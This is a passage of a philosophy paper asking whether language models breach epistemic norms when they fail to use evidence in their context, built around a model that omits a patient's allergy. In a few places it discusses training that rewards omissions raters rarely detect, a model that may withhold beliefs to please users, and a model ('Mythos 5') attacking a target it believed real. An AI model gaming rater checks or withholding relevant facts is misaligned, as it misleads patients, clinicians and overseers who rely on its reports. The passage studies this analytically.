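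Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, so they don't look for an inner representation. The system's beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. If an agent that has the goal of treating the patient safely reads the patient's record and orders amoxicillin, its action promotes that goal only if amoxicillin is safe for this patient. An interpretationist therefore has reason to credit the agent with the false belief that the drug is safe. The surgeon's summary gives an interpretationist much less evidence of a false belief. Cappelen and Dever argue that anything that answers questions must have the beliefs that make answering intelligible, but leaving out an allergy doesn't answer any question.

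Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to this approach may be that models behave very differently when a prompt changes slightly. One reply is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs. If so, we couldn't learn what the first agent believed by asking about antibiotics in a second session. We could still learn whether the information about the allergy was available to the first agent, because the two agents are thinkers of the same type and Simion's account requires only that. Another reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. In that case, the model may have a belief about the allergy that it left out of the summary.

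Measuring a model's credences is harder still. Keeling and Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that nobody can reliably infer a model's confidence in a claim from the probability of a string of words. If they are right, comparing a model's answers with and without the nurse's note measures only the note's effect on the words. The comparison could show that the model ignored the note, but not that the model's credence stayed the same.

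### What training selects for

Perhaps the norm applies to anything with the right function. This fits Simion's comparison of minds with lungs, since lungs can fail without believing anything. In the account of function that Simion (2025), in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, defends, a thing of type T has the function of producing an effect E in a system S if and only if:

1. things of type T produced E in the past;
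2. producing E benefited S or its ancestors; and
3. that benefit helps to explain why T continues to exist in S.

This is an etiological account, meaning that a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. The kind of benefit determines the kind of function, so an epistemic benefit gives an epistemic function. Simion adds that a trait can get its function from learning, without selection over generations, if positive feedback explains why the trait persists.

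Training a language model looks like feedback of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein compare it to natural selection, because changes to the parameters persist if they reduce the model's errors. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments aren't. If they are right, models have functions, though it isn't obvious which.

The clearest candidate for a language model's function is producing likely text. The first stage of training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Using the context usually helps with that, so this function gives some support to a norm of uptake. But it sets the standard by what people write, even when the evidence supports something else. Suppose people who write surgical summaries leave out a recorded allergy 30% of the time. If the software samples words according to the model's probabilities,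 a model that performed this function perfectly would also leave it out 30% of the time.

Later training favours answers that people approve of. Mollo and Millière argue that this can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because the people who rate answers prefer accurate ones. But raters can reward accuracy only as far as they can check it, and omissions are hard to notice. If raters deduct ten points for a missing allergy but notice only one such omission in twenty, the expected penalty is half a point. If leaving out the allergy makes room for a sentence worth one point, training will favour the omission, and a model that omits the allergy will be doing what training selected it to do.

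It is harder to show that a model has the function of producing knowledge. A correct answer gives the user knowledge, but Simion's second condition requires a benefit to the system or its ancestors. For human inquiry, Simion counts knowledge itself as the epistemic benefit. A model could benefit in that way only if it could know things, which again raises the question of whether it has beliefs. Its function might instead be to produce knowledge in its users. That suits a product sold as a source of information, but an encyclopaedia has the same function, and nobody would say that an encyclopaedia that fails to inform its readers of an important fact has failed to believe something.

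Simion's argument that the function of human inquiry is to produce knowledge is also weaker when applied to models. She argues that practices tend to aim at the most valuable goal they can achieve, and that people can easily gain knowledge and rarely have true beliefs that fall short of it. Joren and colleagues found that models often give correct answers when their context doesn't settle the question. Some of those answers are lucky guesses, so being right without knowing may be fairly common for models.

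### Mixed functions in people and models

Flores doubts that human cognition has a purely epistemic function either. Our ancestors benefited from knowledge, but perhaps mainly when it was useful and not too painful. Flores cites theorists who hold that the mind shields people from despair, that social rewards shape what they believe, and that some beliefs signal group membership. A belief that persists because it pleases friends is quite like a model's answer that persists because it pleased a rater. So if having mixed functions exempted models from the norm, it would exempt people too.

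As a repair, Flores suggests assigning the function of producing knowledge to certain capacities within human cognition instead of to the whole. Other parts of the mind can then mask those capacities. The same could be true of a model. Some mechanisms might persist because they carry facts from the context into the answer, and others because they make answers pleasant to read. When the second kind overrides the first, the model would fail to do something that part of it has the function of doing. To adopt this repair, Simion would have to accept that masks can lie inside the thinker, which she denies. The mechanisms would also be hard to identify in a model, since Li and colleagues found that a single attention head can promote the use of context in one prompt and hinder it in another.

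Even if everyone agreed on a language model's function, failing to perform it wouldn't by itself breach a norm. Lungs that stop absorbing oxygen are malfunctioning, but they haven't violated a duty. Flores gives the example of the uterus, whose function is to nourish a fetus. A uterus can do that well or badly, but its function gives no one a reason to become pregnant. Simion answers that epistemic norms matter to us because knowledge is generally good for our survival. Flores replies that hoarding food in a famine is also good for survival, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hoard. Simion's answer is even weaker for a language model, which stays in service because people like it and pay for it.

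So a process inside a model might malfunction, judged by what training selected it for, without the model having any duty to believe. This is the main difficulty with extending Simion's argument to models. It is easy to accept that a malfunction is a breach in the case of Alice, who is a thinker with beliefs about other things, but the example of the lungs shows that not every malfunction is a breach.

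### What people rely on a model to do

Flores proposes that epistemic norms get their force from people's dependence on one another for information. Because of this dependence, people have an interest in knowing whom they can rely on, and everyone has the role of a potential informant. Feldman had already tied epistemic duties to roles. Teachers ought to explain things clearly even if they are incompetent, so such duties don't depend on ability. Simion objects that mafia bosses have roles too, and nobody thinks their duties carry much weight. This objection doesn't seem to apply to the role of informant, because the point of that role is to pass on knowledge.

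Many people now use language models as informants. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and actively shapes its information environment. They set aside whether such agents can form justified beliefs, because the agents' effects on people and other agents are what matter for ethics and safety. In their classification, these agents may work as scientists, journalists, archivists or educators.

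The standards that Marchal and colleagues propose don't depend on belief either. An agent should be demonstrably competent, which includes working out the consequences of new information. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should be able to update what it says about the Catholic Church's views. Its conclusions should be open to refutation, so on request it should show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its answer. It should also behave as an honest and humble inquirer would. Under the second standard, a model that set the allergy aside in its summary because of an allergist's later test should be able to explain that, so that the surgeon can tell a justified rejection from an oversight.

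A model's role also helps to determine which facts it has to take up. A medical assistant preparing a patient for surgery needs to take up the allergy in the patient's record, but a research assistant counting heart attacks in the same record may not need to. The role therefore solves the problem of choosing ten facts from 2,000, which ranking them by ease of use only partly solved. The drawback, as Nelson predicted, is that the choice now depends on practical purposes.

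A sentence in the prompt can also change a model's role. If someone asks the same model to turn the record into a short story, it has no reason to list the patient's allergies. A role-based norm would therefore bind a model in a particular use, not the trained model as such. It also isn't clear that relying on something is enough to give it duties, since people rely on smoke alarms too. Unlike a smoke alarm, a nurse who takes a job agrees to do it, or at least understands what other people expect.

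### A norm for answers and actions

If belief, function and role all leave the matter open, a norm that doesn't mention belief may be more useful. It could run as follows:

A system's answers and actions should be appropriate given p if its context contains sufficient and undefeated evidence for p, the system can easily use that evidence, and p matters to its task.

The hospital's model would breach this norm if it omitted the allergy from a summary meant for choosing an antibiotic, or if it recommended amoxicillin. Replacing "penicillin" with "latex" in the nurse's note would again be a way to check. An agent would also breach the norm if it read that an account had no duplicate charge and refunded one anyway, whether or not it believed anything about the account.

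But the norm about answers and actions doesn't distinguish some failures that the norm of uptake does. If Mythos 5 believed that its target was real and attacked anyway, it had taken up the fact, but under this norm its failure would count as the same as that of a model that never registered the statement. The same is true of a summariser that believes the patient is allergic but writes about something else.

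One way to distinguish failing to register a fact from failing to act on it is to look at many possible outputs from the same context, including answers to direct questions. A model that attacks a person but correctly answers that the person is real would then count as having registered the fact. But on some accounts of belief, a stable pattern of such answers and actions is more or less what believing something consists in. So if the norm makes this distinction, it seems to depend on something very close to belief.

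It is also unclear whether the crude version is an epistemic norm at all, since epistemic norms are about forming and revising beliefs. But Simion counts assertions among the moves in inquiry that epistemic norms govern, so the false statement "no known allergies" could breach one. A summary that doesn't mention allergies makes no such assertion, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

### Broken tools and breached norms

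A sceptic will say that all this describes a defective product. If dust in a smoke alarm's sensor keeps it from responding to smoke that reaches it, the alarm fails to meet its specification, and the owner cleans or replaces it. Saying that the alarm also breached a norm of uptake adds nothing. Likewise, if the hospital needed summaries that include allergies, it has a faulty summariser and should repair or replace it. This argument doesn't commit the redescription fallacy, because the sceptic can accept that the model has rich internal representations and claim only that the standard belongs to the people who make and use the model.

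A language model responds to standards in ways an alarm can't. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system produces output that conforms to norms and adjusts it when somebody points out a violation. A norm-responsible agent recognises that the norms apply to it and treats its claims as commitments it must answer for. If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and uses the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but it might repeat the mistake in a new one. Leighton concludes that current models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible, and holds that this is a difference in kind, not degree.

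An experiment on Moore's paradox fits this description. The paradox is that a sentence like "It's raining, but I don't believe it" can be true, although nobody can sensibly assert it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. In general the models rated them as worse than ordinary sentences and better than contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was a pupil reading the first half aloud from a worksheet rather than asserting it, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 53 with it.

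However, the models didn't seem to reach these judgments by thinking about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues asked each model which sentences it could say given various evidence and beliefs. They then asked what evidence and beliefs someone who said each sentence might have, and the two sets of answers didn't match. Some models' reasoning mentioned Moore in more than 89% of cases, which suggests they were recalling the paradox from training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned it as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. This is good evidence that something can respond to a norm of assertion without reasoning from what the norm requires of a speaker. It is weaker evidence about uptake, because the experiment didn't test whether models make their own answers fit the evidence they are given.

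Requiring norm-responsibility for a breach would be too demanding. Alice can fail by looking at a table and not noticing it, even if she doesn't think of herself as subject to a norm. Young children have beliefs and can respond badly to plain evidence well before they can defend a claim. A person with severe amnesia who apologises for a mistake and makes it again ten minutes later is still mistaken both times. Leighton could reply that Alice is at least capable of reflecting on her beliefs, but that reply doesn't cover young children.

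So the sceptic seems right about a model without beliefs. Its failures are defects and not breaches of the norm, however much its output resembles a person's. If a model has beliefs, the comparison with a smoke alarm is much less convincing, because the alarm has no beliefs to revise. The sceptic would then need a further reason why a child ought to revise its beliefs in response to evidence but a model need not.

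### Assessment, blame and the bearer of the failure

We can assess something without blaming it. A search dog that walks past a buried skier has failed at its task, and its handler may want to know why, but it would be odd to resent the dog. Blame involves attitudes such as resentment, and it makes most sense when its target can answer for what happened. Leighton thinks models cannot do this, so responsibility returns to their developers, the organisations that deploy them and the people who use them. That seems right about blame, but we can still say that the model did badly.

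It doesn't follow that those people breached the norm of uptake. Neither the developer nor the managers who bought the software saw the patient's record. The trained parameters were fixed before the model received the nurse's note, and writing the summary didn't change them. Only one run of the model had the note in its context. The surgeon could have opened page 212 but relied on the summary. If a run of a model can't be subject to the norm, then quite possibly nobody breached it, even if the patient comes to harm and several people are at fault in other ways.

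Those other faults depend on what each person knew or should have checked. If the software cut off the record before page 212, the model never received that page, and the fault lies with whoever built or configured the software. The hospital may be at fault if it knew of an easy remedy, such as Chen and colleagues' repetition of the allergy list, and didn't use it. If a developer ignored evidence of frequent omissions from its own tests, that would be a human failure of uptake.

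It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the trained model or the agent built on it, since the same model may use a fact with one set of tools and miss it with another. Marchal and colleagues recommend recording which instance of an agent produced a piece of information and who authorised it. With such records, investigators could run the same model on the same context with different scaffolds. If the model missed the allergy every time, training would be the likely cause. If it missed the allergy with only one scaffold, the designers would need to fix that scaffold.

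Treating each run as a separate agent makes blame awkward to assign. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to produce 10,000 summaries a year, and 1% of them omit an important allergy. On this view, 100 agents each fail once and cease to exist before they can learn from the mistake. The omission rate is a property of the trained model and its deployment, and only the developer and the hospital can reduce it.
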